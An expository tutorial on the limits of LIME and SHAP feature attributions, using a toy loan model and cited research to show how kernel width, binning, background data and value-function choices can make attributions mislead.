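# The limits of LIME and SHAP, from single predictions to groups

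## Explaining one prediction and describing a group

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past records and then applies to new ones. A bank might fit one to the records of former borrowers and use it to score new loan applicants. The items in each record, such as income, savings and employment status, are the model's input features, and the score is its output. A person can follow the arithmetic of a short decision tree or a weighted sum of five features, but many of the more accurate models are too complex for that. A random forest may combine thousands of decision trees, and a neural network passes its inputs through layers of weights that mean nothing to a person individually. Engineers call such a model a black box because they can try any input and see the output but can't follow the computation in between.

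LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are probably the two most popular tools for explaining black-box models. Both produce a feature attribution, which is a list of numbers giving each input feature's contribution to the model's output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from two looser terms, interpretability and explanation. It defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict or audit a model's behaviour from its structure. Explanation is a broad category that includes rules, comparable cases and statements such as "a higher income would have got you the loan". Attribution is narrower than either term and refers to dividing a single prediction among the input features.

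The shares have a common form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call a method additive if it explains a prediction by a base value plus one score for each feature present:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $M$ is the number of features, $\phi_0$ is the base value, $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $z'_i$ is 1 when that feature is present and 0 when it is absent. With every feature present, the total should come close to the model's output. LIME and SHAP both fit this definition but compute the scores differently. Both are local, meaning they explain one prediction at a time, whereas a global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour.

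Analysts usually compute attributions for thousands of applicants, average them, and treat the averages as facts about a group of people or about the model in general. The assumptions behind this interpretation are easiest to see in a model small enough that everyone can agree on what it does.

### A loan model with a simple rule

Suppose a lender's model takes three features: employment status, an income score and a savings score. For a salaried applicant the output is the income score. For a self-employed applicant it is the savings score. Writing $E = 1$ for salaried and $E = 0$ for self-employed, the whole model is

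$$f = E \times \text{income} + (1 - E) \times \text{savings}$$

Half the applicants are salaried. The two scores are independent of each other and of employment status. Each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a score of 0 is average and a score of 2 is strong. Applicant A is salaried, with an income score of 0.5 and a savings score of 2. The model outputs 0.5 for A without using the savings score, even though it is the most striking value in A's file.

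This rule is short enough to explain without LIME or SHAP. That makes it a useful test, because we can check their attributions against a description we already know is correct.

For A, the output equals the income score. Raising A's income score by 1 raises the output by 1, while changing the savings score to any value leaves the output at 0.5. Employment status also affects A's output, by determining which score counts. If A were reclassified as self-employed, the output would rise to 2, because the savings score would count instead of the income score.

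The model's output depends only on income for salaried applicants and only on savings for the self-employed. The outputs of the two groups have the same mean and spread, so an auditor who compared only those figures would not see that the model applies a different rule to each group.

Overall, employment status determines which of the two scores becomes the output, and each score counts for half the applicants. The description needs to include the role of employment status. Without it, the description becomes something like "income and savings matter equally", which is true in the sense that adding 1 to everyone's income score raises the average output by 0.5, as does adding 1 to everyone's savings score. But for any one applicant, each change raises the output by either 1 or 0. A formula that gave each score half weight would assign A an output of 1.25.

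### Four kinds of claim

The claim "Savings played no part in A's score" is about one prediction, and one can check it by changing A's savings and running the model again.

"Savings play no part in the scores of salaried applicants" is a claim about how the model behaves on a subgroup. Applicant A's record alone cannot establish it, because a more complicated model might use savings to score other salaried applicants but not A.

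"The model uses savings for half its applicants" is a claim about the model's overall behaviour, which depends on who applies as well as on the model's rule. If nine in ten applicants were salaried, the figure would fall to a tenth even though the model hadn't changed.

"Salaried people with larger savings are more likely to repay" is a claim about the people in the data, so experimenting with the model cannot settle it. Testing it requires repayment records, which the loan example doesn't include. Savings might predict repayment among salaried people very well, and whoever built the model may have missed it.

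These claims are easy to confuse because the same bar chart of feature scores can seem to support all of them. They also have different audiences. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper on how financial regulators might handle AI models, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while a customer who has just been refused credit wants a local one. An explanation of a subgroup can be treated as either kind. Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare*, note that the explanation of a patient cohort can be seen as a global explanation of a smaller population or as a collection of local explanations for its members. In the loan model, these two approaches should agree, because the rule for salaried applicants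 is also the right account of each salaried applicant, but whether they do depends on what the local scores measure.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, states that an explanation should correspond to the model's behaviour near the input it explains. It adds that this local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because features that matter globally may not matter locally, and vice versa. In the loan model, for example, savings determine the output for half of all applicants but have no effect on the output for A.

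For the gap between the model and the people there is a neat demonstration in Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2023), *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*. They took 1,500 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health database, and trained four different models on the same ten features to separate people who had had a heart attack from people who had not. The models were about equally accurate. Yet in the SHAP rankings body mass index came last of the ten for two of the models, seventh for another and third for the remaining one. For a single participant, LIME counted alcohol consumption as evidence of a heart attack under two models and as evidence against it under the other two. The people were the same every time and only the model changed, so these scores cannot be read directly as measurements of what goes with heart attacks. (The experiment is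 small, and it would take more than four models to say how large such swings usually are.)

Causal claims, such as the claim that saving more would make A a safer borrower, are even harder to support. Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference distribution, and that these are causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which rarely hold.

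### Terms for what can go wrong

Two features interact when one feature's effect on the output depends on the value of the other. In the loan model, income has an effect of 1 or 0 depending on employment status. Words can interact too. In *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) ran LIME on a neural network that had classified the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad", though neither word is positive by itself. The pair produced the prediction, but a list with one number per word can't show that.

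Collinearity is strong correlation between input features, which lets a model use one in place of another. For example, a lender could build two models that predict equally well, one relying on annual salary and the other on income tax paid, and their attributions would be very different. Salih and colleagues warn that a feature strongly linked to the outcome can receive a low score because another feature has already supplied the same information.

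An off-distribution input is a combination of feature values that does not occur in the real data, such as a 20-year-old applicant with thirty years of work experience. LIME and SHAP both alter inputs and record the model's outputs, and the alterations can produce such combinations. The model still returns a number for an impossible applicant, but that number may not reflect how it treats real applicants.

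The loan model has an interaction, but its features are independent. No feature can act as a proxy for another, and any income score can occur with any savings score in either employment group. Collinearity and impossible applicants therefore can't explain a misleading attribution for this model.

Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the model does, and it is always relative to a stated test. For example, if the test is to change A's savings and leave the rest of A's file alone, only a score of zero for savings is faithful. If the test lets employment status vary too, savings can make a difference, and a nonzero score may pass. Disagreements about whether a method is faithful are often about which test to use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the lack of a universally accepted measure of correctness among the limitations that regulators should know about.

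Stability is how little an explanation changes when something that should not matter changes, such as the random seed, the number that starts a program's random sampling. Stability is desirable, but it is a much weaker property than faithfulness. For example, a program that printed "income 1, savings 0" for every applicant would be perfectly stable, but its explanation would be wrong for every self-employed applicant.

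### How LIME and SHAP became standard

Ribeiro and colleagues developed LIME out of concern that accuracy figures can mislead. They trained a classifier to tell messages from a Christian newsgroup from messages in an atheist one, and it classified 94% of the test messages correctly. But LIME's explanation of a single prediction showed the classifier relying on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would be useless elsewhere, and explaining one prediction was enough to signal the problem.

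To help users decide whether to trust a model as a whole, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed showing them a small, varied selection of explained predictions. In their experiments, non-experts using LIME could pick which of two classifiers would generalise better. In their companion paper on model-agnostic methods, they concede that local explanations may be inconsistent with one another, since a flexible model may use a feature in different ways depending on the other features, as the loan model does.

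The companion paper also makes the practical argument that probably did most to spread the idea. If the explainer treats every model as a black box, a company can replace its random forest with a neural network and still give its staff the same kind of explanation in the same format. It can also compare two candidate models whose internals have nothing in common, and it doesn't have to give up accuracy to get some kind of explanation.

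A year later, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, were all additive in the sense given above. They then listed three properties one might want such a method to have. The scores should add up exactly to the output; a missing feature should score zero; and if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score should not fall. They proved that only the scores given by the Shapley formula from game theory have all three properties. This uniqueness result was very attractive to practitioners, who had no obvious way to choose among many rival methods. However, it holds for a given way of representing missing features, and the theorem does not specify which way to use.

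Speed also helped SHAP spread. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes how later work extended SHAP to models built from decision trees, which are common in business. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports on a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Gradient boosting, which typically builds a model from many small trees, made up 32% of all reported uses of AI, far more than any other type of model. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explainability method and 64% used Shapley additive explanations.

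Those percentages are from 2024, and the mix of systems has since shifted. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) puts generative AI at 56% of the systems that firms reported in the next edition, while foundation models accounted for 17% of uses in 2024. The comparison is rough because the respondents and questions changed between editions, but credit-scoring trees now make up a much smaller share of what a survey of AI in finance covers.

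SHAP is also used outside finance. Stiglic and colleagues cite its use to explain predictions of low blood oxygen during surgery, which raised anaesthetists' anticipation of such events by 15%. Salih and colleagues counted the stars that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to ten explanation tools. SHAP and LIME had the most, although a star indicates interest more than use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues summarise guidance from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, which suggests that insurers could make the use of tools such as Shapley values or LIME a condition for deploying a complex system, while recognising the limits of those tools.

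The anaesthetist needs an explanation of one prediction for one patient, but a bank supervisor usually wants to understand the model overall. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that SHAP can show a supervisor "which factors contributed most to the credit score of applicants in general". This claim about the whole model is drawn from scores that Lundberg and Lee defined for a particular prediction. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also warn, among their limitations, that explanations may not hold when generalised to a broader population.

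## What LIME computes

LIME explains a prediction by running the model on thousands of altered copies of the input and fitting a simple weighted sum to the outputs. The user sees only a bar chart of the sum's coefficients. What the bars mean depends on which copies the software made and how much each one counted in the fit.

### The algorithm step by step

A model may represent a sentence as hundreds of numbers that mean nothing individually, so LIME first describes the input as parts a person can recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues call this the interpretable representation. For text the parts are words, and for images they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, called superpixels. The original input becomes a string of ones, and an altered copy has a zero wherever a part is missing. This step limits what an explanation can express. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs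 as "retro", no list of present and absent patches can explain why, because the tone is in all of them.

Next, LIME makes the altered copies and records the model's output for each. For text, the software picks at random how many distinct words to delete, then picks which ones, and removes every occurrence of each (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*).

In the third step, a function called the proximity kernel gives each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original. The kernel's width sets how fast the weight falls. A narrow kernel gives much weight only to copies that closely resemble the original, while a very wide one weights all copies about equally.

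Finally, LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs and keeps only a few features, so that the chart stays readable. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \big\{ \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g) \big\}$$

with

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z' \in \mathcal{Z}} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

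The input to explain is $x$, the black-box model is $f$, and the resulting explanation is $\xi(x)$. An altered copy of the input is $z$, its string of ones and zeros is $z'$, and the set of all copies is $\mathcal{Z}$. The simple model that stands in for $f$, often called the surrogate, is $g$, and it comes from a family $G$, usually weighted sums. The distance is $D$, the kernel width is $\sigma$, and the weight of copy $z$ is $\pi_x(z)$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ adds up the surrogate's squared errors, each multiplied by its copy's weight. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalizes the surrogate's complexity.

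Ribeiro and colleagues set $\Omega$ to infinity for any sum with more than $K$ features. The resulting optimization problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they approximate it by choosing $K$ features with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitting those features by least squares. Features that aren't chosen don't appear in the chart. Readers can easily assume that a missing feature scored zero, when it may only have ranked just below the chosen $K$.

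### The default settings

Most users never change the settings, so the defaults matter more than the general formula. The LIME library's documentation lists the defaults for tabular data, and Mardaoui and Garreau give them for text.

| Setting | Tables | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Parts in the fitted sum | For each column, whether the value lies in the same quarter of the training data as the original | For each distinct word, whether it is present |
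| Altered copies | 5,000, with each column drawn separately | 5,000, with random words deleted |
| Distance | Euclidean | Cosine (1 minus the cosine of the angle between two strings) |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 (entered as 25, because the code multiplies distances by 100) |
| Fit | Ridge regression | Ridge regression |

Ridge regression penalizes large coefficients, but with 5,000 copies and the default widths, the penalty has almost no effect. For tables, the library shows up to ten features. If the user asks for six or fewer, it adds features one at a time. Otherwise, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest products of coefficient and value.

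*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses this default version in detail. The software cuts each numerical column into four bins with equal numbers of training records, so the bar in the chart is a score for "savings in the top quarter" rather than for savings in general. To make a copy, the software picks a bin for each column at random and then a value within that bin. Two applicants who fall in the same bin for every column get the same explanation, apart from random noise, but a tiny change that moves one of them into another bin can change that applicant's explanation completely. Because the software draws each column separately, the copies lose any correlation between columns, and many of them may be off-distribution inputs.

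The default kernel for tables is also surprisingly wide. The library's weight is $\exp(-D^2/2\nu^2)$, where $\nu$ is the width. (The original paper's formula omits the 2, so the same width gives different weights in the two.) If a copy has every feature in a different bin from the original, $D^2$ equals the number of features, and the copy's weight is 0.41 however many features there are, compared with 1 for an exact match. For text, a copy with half its words missing has about half the weight of the full document.

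### What the coefficients estimate

In the simplest case, with a very wide kernel, Garreau and von Luxburg show that each coefficient for tabular data approaches a difference between two averages:

$$\beta_j = \frac{p}{p-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \mid b_j = b_j^*\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\big]\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the number of bins per feature, $b_j$ is the bin of feature $j$ in an altered copy, and $b_j^*$ is the bin of feature $j$ in the input being explained. Multiplying the bracket by $p/(p-1)$ gives the model's average output over copies that share the input's bin for feature $j$, minus its average over copies that do not. With a narrower kernel, the averages are weighted. The difference is a sensible quantity, but it describes the model's behaviour across many altered copies of the applicant's record, not just at the record itself.

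LIME gives a feature that the model never uses a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. The explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations, so the chart for a random forest combines the charts for its trees. With enough copies, the coefficients settle around fixed values, but the number of copies that the proof requires grows very quickly as the kernel narrows. The section on stability covers the variation between runs that researchers have measured in practice.

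In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied a slightly modified LIME, with bins but no penalty, in which the kernel measures distance between the actual values. They proved that when the model is linear (a weighted sum of its features), each LIME coefficient is proportional to the model's partial derivative for that feature, which is how much the output changes per unit of the feature.

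The constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature, though, and depends on the kernel width. In one test, the model had ten features but used only two of them, $f = 10x_1 - 10x_2$. With a width of 1, LIME correctly gave the eight unused features coefficients near zero. But it gave the first feature about 11.4 and the second about −4.1, although the two matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not.

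The bins explain this, because for a linear model a feature's coefficient depends on the gap between its weighted average inside the input's bin and its weighted average outside. Narrowing the kernel moves the weighted centre of the copies from the overall mean towards the input. If that centre passes through the exact middle of the input's bin, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is zero, however strongly the model relies on the feature. An exact zero requires a specific kernel width, but nearby widths also shrink the coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that users should not read too much into the size of the coefficients, although LIME presents its output as a chart of those sizes. In a later analysis of the default version, they find that coefficients can cancel there too.

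Text has the same problem. For a linear text model, Mardaoui and Garreau find that a word's coefficient is roughly the model's own coefficient multiplied by a measure of how distinctive the word is in the document. For more complicated models, the width can even reverse the sign of a word's coefficient. In one experiment, the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it at widths above 0.2, and they know of no principled way to choose between the two. For images, *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that when the model is smooth, a superpixel's coefficient resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. An integrated gradient averages the model's sensitivity to a pixel along a path from a reference image to the real one, so this score also reflects the model's behaviour away from the input.

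### LIME on the loan model

In the loan model, only income counts for Applicant A, who is salaried with an income score of 0.5 and a savings score of 2. A correct explanation would therefore give income an effect of 1 and savings an effect of 0.

To isolate the effect of the kernel, suppose that LIME uses the two scores without bins and fits the sum without a penalty. It draws altered copies from the applicant population, so half of them have A's employment status flipped to self-employed. Let $q$ be the share of the total kernel weight on those flipped copies.

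Raising income by 1 raises the output by 1 in the salaried copies and by 0 in the flipped ones. The average effect, counting each copy by its weight, is $1 - q$. For savings it is the other way round, and the average is $q$. Since the three features are independent and the kernel keeps them so, the fitted coefficients are exactly these averages:

$$\beta_{\text{income}} = 1 - q, \qquad \beta_{\text{savings}} = q$$

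LIME's coefficients can change with the kernel width even when the model and the applicant stay the same. If the kernel is so wide that a flipped copy counts as much as any other, $q$ is 0.5 and LIME rates income and savings as equally important to A. If a flipped copy has a tenth of the weight of an otherwise identical salaried one, $q$ is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09, and the coefficients are 0.91 and 0.09.

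The same calculation gives the other columns below, using the library's kernel and copies centred on the population mean. (The last column is the local R-squared, which measures how well the sum fits.)

| Kernel width | $q$ | Income | Savings | Salaried status | Local R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1.30 (default for three columns) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.43 | −0.56 | 0.56 |
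| 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.09 | −1.23 | 0.90 |
| Close to zero | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.50 | 1.00 |

With the widest kernel, employment status gets a score of zero, although it determines which rule applies. In the last row it gets −1.5, which is correct because A would score 1.5 higher if self-employed.

The user thus chooses what "local" means, usually by keeping the default kernel width. A very narrow kernel works for this model because the copies can be as close to A as one likes and the arithmetic above assumes an unlimited number of them. With a finite sample, a narrow kernel needs many more copies to give equally precise estimates. At a width of 0.47, the 5,000 copies around A carry about as much information as 200 equally weighted ones, compared with about 2,700 at the default width.

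Bins make the explanation of A worse. A's income of 0.5 falls in the third quarter of applicants, and A's savings of 2 fall in the top quarter. With the library's default bins and width, and values spread within each bin as they are among real applicants, the coefficients are about 0.25 for income, 0.72 for savings and −0.08 for salaried status. The chart would show savings as by far the most important feature for A, even though the model ignores A's savings. Part of the reason is that self-employed copies carry 43% of the weight. The other reason is that the top quarter of savings scores is much further from the other savings scores than the third quarter of income scores is from the other income scores.

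Amoukou and Brunel (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Regional Explanations*, using a model of the same type, which switches between two weighted sums depending on the sign of another feature. They argue that LIME credits features that are irrelevant to the prediction even when the features are independent and the computation is exact. On the loan model, LIME makes this error at every width above zero, but the error ranges from negligible to half of the effect.

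Averaging LIME coefficients over many applicants does not remove their dependence on the kernel width. In the fit without bins, every salaried applicant gets the same savings coefficient, $q$, so their average is also $q$. The global importance score that Ribeiro and colleagues build from LIME coefficients depends on the kernel width in the same way.

### What the local R-squared certifies

The library returns an R-squared with each explanation, which is the share of the variation in the model's outputs, over the weighted altered copies, that the fitted sum reproduces. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users an estimate of this kind, and in their companion paper they suggest that software could withhold explanations that fit too badly. In the table above, R-squared rises as the coefficients approach the right answer, as it should.

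The R-squared can also be high for a bad explanation. Suppose nine in ten applicants are salaried, the kernel is very wide, and LIME is explaining the prediction for a self-employed applicant. Nine tenths of the copies follow the salaried rule, so LIME gives income 0.9 and savings 0.1, the reverse of what matters for this applicant. The R-squared is still 0.82, because the sum describes the majority well. This is a particular problem when studying a minority group, because explanations of its members can score well while describing other people.

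A low R-squared is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a lender's model outputs only the income score. With default bins, LIME gives A's income 0.43 and the other two features nothing. That ranking is correct, yet the R-squared is only about 0.04, because the surrogate uses only whether income is in the third quarter, while the score varies over the whole range. The R-squared for the actual loan model is about 0.13 with default bins, so a user who set a minimum R-squared would probably reject both explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg's first paper also reports that even when the model is linear, the surrogate's output for the input it explains generally differs from the model's.

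The local R-squared measures how closely the sum matches the model's output on copies that the software generated, using weights that the user chose. It is useful for comparing explanations made with the same settings, but it doesn't measure the fit on real records or show whether the neighbourhood was the right one.

### Variants of LIME

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) survey the many attempts to repair LIME in *Which LIME should I trust?* and sort its problems into five kinds: locality, fidelity, interpretability, stability and efficiency. They warn that these problems depend on one another. For instance, making explanations more local can make them slower to compute. The best-known variants mostly try to improve stability.

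DLIME, the deterministic version, replaces the random copies with real training records. It sorts the records into clusters, finds the cluster nearest to the input and fits the sum to the records in it, so the same input always gets the same explanation. But if A's cluster mixes salaried and self-employed applicants, the fit will still split the credit between income and savings. The user also needs access to suitable records and has to choose the clusters.

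S-LIME keeps the random copies but adjusts how many it draws. As it selects features, it tests whether the leading candidate is ahead of the next by more than chance, and draws more copies if the result is unclear. This addresses the noise in feature selection but leaves the kernel unchanged, so on the loan model at the default width, S-LIME would consistently give a savings coefficient of about 0.43.

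BayLIME changes the fit by using Bayesian regression, which combines the evidence from the copies with prior beliefs about the coefficients. Someone has to supply these beliefs, perhaps from another explanation method. When there are few copies, the prior keeps the coefficients stable. A good prior can improve the explanation, but a mistaken one will keep the coefficients stable at the wrong values.

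GLIME makes narrow neighbourhoods practical. With a narrow kernel, ordinary LIME still draws copies from a wide area but gives most of them tiny weights, and the ridge penalty, negligible at default widths, starts to shrink the coefficients. GLIME draws its copies directly from the neighbourhood, so each one can carry full weight. I would count this as the most useful of these repairs for the loan model, but the method does not determine how narrow the neighbourhood should be.

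None of those four changes mainly addresses impossible inputs, though DLIME's use of real records partly does. Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020) address them directly in *MeLIME*. They trained a neural network to predict the length of a spiral from the two coordinates of a point on it. Near the point (0, 8) the curve runs almost horizontally, so the length depends mainly on the first coordinate. LIME gave high importance to the second because many of its copies lay off the spiral, where there was no training data. MeLIME estimates how the training data are distributed and draws copies that resemble them, adding batches until the coefficients stop changing. It correctly identified the first coordinate as the more important one, and the direction of its effect.

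MeLIME still requires the user to set the radius of the neighbourhood. For Applicant A, savings would get a score of zero if the radius were small enough to exclude self-employed applicants, but not if it were larger.

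## What SHAP computes

SHAP takes the difference between one prediction and the model's average output and divides it among the features. In the loan model, the average output is 0. Applicant A, who is salaried with an income score of 0.5 and a savings score of 2, gets 0.5, so SHAP divides 0.5 among the three features. To calculate each feature's share, SHAP needs to know what the model would predict from only some of A's features. The model can't make those predictions directly because it requires a value for every feature.

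### The value function

The value function, written $v(S)$, supplies the missing figure. It assigns a prediction to every set $S$ of known features. The usual version keeps A's values for the features in $S$, copies the other values from the records of other applicants, runs the model on each of these mixed records and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

Here $x_S$ stands for A's values of the known features, and $X_{\bar S}$ for the values of the remaining features, which come from a set of records called the background data. $v$ is the average output over the background data when no features are known, and A's actual output when all of them are.

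Suppose only A's savings score is known. Half of the background applicants are self-employed, and giving them A's savings score makes the model output 2. The other half are salaried, so the model outputs their own income scores, which average 0. The value is the average over both halves, which is 1. The other seven values are calculated the same way.

| Known about A | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
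| Employment status | 0 |
| Income | 0.25 |
| Savings | 1 |
| Employment status and income | 0.5 |
| Employment status and savings | 0 |
| Income and savings | 1.25 |
| All three | 0.5 |

### The Shapley formula and its axioms

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a group among its players. The players join the group one at a time, and each gets the change in the group's winnings at the moment of joining. Since that change depends on who has already joined, each player's final share is the average over all possible orders. SHAP treats the features as the players and $v$ as the winnings:

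$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $M$ features and $|S|$ is the number of features in $S$. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. With three features, it is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or contains both other features, and 1/6 when $S$ contains just one of them.

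The case for this formula rests on four axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole difference between the prediction and the average output.
- Symmetry: two features get the same score if adding either one always changes $v$ by the same amount, whatever else is known.
- Null player: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Linearity: if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. For example, the scores for the average of two trees are the averages of the scores for each tree.

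Only the Shapley formula satisfies all four. Lundberg and Lee argued that their three properties made symmetry redundant. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows by counterexample that the uniqueness result also needs symmetry. Crediting the features in a single fixed order, instead of averaging over all orders, gives scores that have the three properties but generally differ from Shapley's.

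The axioms can also produce odd results. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) consider a model that multiplies independent features, each with mean 0. The expected output stays at 0 until every feature is known, so the features get equal shares of the output. If there are two features with values of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each gets 0.5.

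A more serious limitation is that all four axioms are about $v$, which someone has to construct from the model, the input and some rule for the unknown features. Two analysts can therefore satisfy every axiom and still report different scores for the same prediction. Sundararajan and Najmi list several constructions researchers have used and conclude that, given this variety, the uniqueness result is no reason to trust any one of them. They then prove their own uniqueness result, with axioms about the model itself, for scores that compare an input with a single reference record. But the user still has to choose the record. For a refused borrower, they suggest one that matches the borrower on features such as age, so that the explanation covers only what the borrower could change.

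### Applicant A over all subsets

Three features can become known in six orders. The table shows how much $v$ changes as each feature is added.

| Order | Employment status | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, income, savings | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Employment, savings, income | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Income, employment, savings | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Income, savings, employment | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
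| Savings, employment, income | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Savings, income, employment | −0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **Average (SHAP value)** | **−0.375** | **0.375** | **0.5** |

The scores add up to 0.5, as efficiency requires. Savings ranks first, although the model ignores A's savings.

Savings gets all its credit from the three orders in which it comes before employment status. Half the background applicants are self-employed, so in these orders learning that A has a savings score of 2 raises the expected output by 1. Learning that A is salaried then removes that gain. SHAP assigns that loss to employment status, which is why being salaried has a negative score.

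The null-player axiom doesn't prevent this, because adding savings changes $v$ for some subsets. The axiom would apply only if the model ignored savings for everyone. Better computation wouldn't help either, because the table is exact and the features are independent. Amoukou and Brunel prove a general theorem of this kind. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can rank a feature irrelevant to a prediction above a relevant one.

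The first two rows give savings a score of zero, and SHAP would do the same if it were restricted to orders that start with employment status. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal of this type, asymmetric Shapley values, which drops symmetry and allows only some orders, such as those that place causes before their effects. Using it requires knowing which orders to allow. In the loan model, starting with employment status would also give employment status itself a score of zero, even though it determines which rule applies.

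### The gap from the average applicant

SHAP's defenders can reply that 0.5 for savings correctly answers a different question, which Kumar and colleagues phrase as "Why f(x) rather than E(f(x))?", where E(f(x)) is the average output. On this reading, SHAP explains why A scored 0.5 more than the average applicant, and savings would have counted for many of the applicants in that average.

SHAP averages A's comparisons with salaried and self-employed applicants, weighting them equally because half the applicants belong to each group. In the comparison with salaried applicants, income gets the whole 0.5 and the other features get nothing. In the comparison with self-employed applicants, income gets 0.25, savings 1 and employment status −0.75. This second set of values is a reasonable account of the difference, because A's savings would be worth a lot under the rule for self-employed applicants,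 but A is salaried and so gets no benefit from them.

This makes the score defensible, but it doesn't answer what most people want to know when they ask why A got 0.5. If A's savings score were 4 instead of 2, the model's output would not change, but in the chart the SHAP value for savings would double to 1 and the value for employment status would fall to −0.875. A customer who saw both charts would reasonably conclude that the model had taken the extra savings into account.

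SHAP values also don't show what would happen if a feature changed. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature, $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For someone with $x = 1$, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so $x$ has a SHAP value of 2. Raising $x$ would lower the output, because 2 is the model's maximum, though the positive SHAP value might suggest that a higher $x$ would help. Kumar and colleagues add that the average output may not describe any real case. For example, if a model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for rejection, and approves half its applicants, the average is 0.5, which no applicant gets.

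The comparison also depends on who is in the background data. Suppose nine in ten background applicants are salaried. Then A's scores are 0.475 for income, 0.1 for savings and −0.075 for employment status. Income now ranks first, although the model, A's file and A's output are all the same as before. (Restricting the background to one subgroup has an even larger effect, covered in the section on subgroup claims.)

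For this reason, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, treat the background as part of the quantity that SHAP estimates rather than as a numerical detail. Users often speed up the calculation by replacing the training records with a few weighted cluster centres, but Hwang and colleagues point out that this estimates a different set of Shapley values.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

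The value function used so far gives marginal SHAP, which takes the unknown values from the background data without regard to the known ones. This is harmless in the loan model, where the features are independent. But in a file that lists both salary and income tax, marginal SHAP would combine a high earner's salary with a low earner's tax bill. Conditional SHAP avoids such records by averaging only over people who share the known values:

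$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then assumed independence and substituted the marginal one to make the calculation feasible. Researchers have since disagreed about whether that substitution was a compromise or an improvement.

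*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) illustrates the difference with two features that are always equal. Both are 0 in half the records and 1 in the other half. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second. For a record where both features are 1, the calculation is as follows.

| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
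| Value with the first feature known | 1 | 1 |
| Value with the second feature known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP value of the first feature** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP value of the second feature** | **0** | **0.25** |

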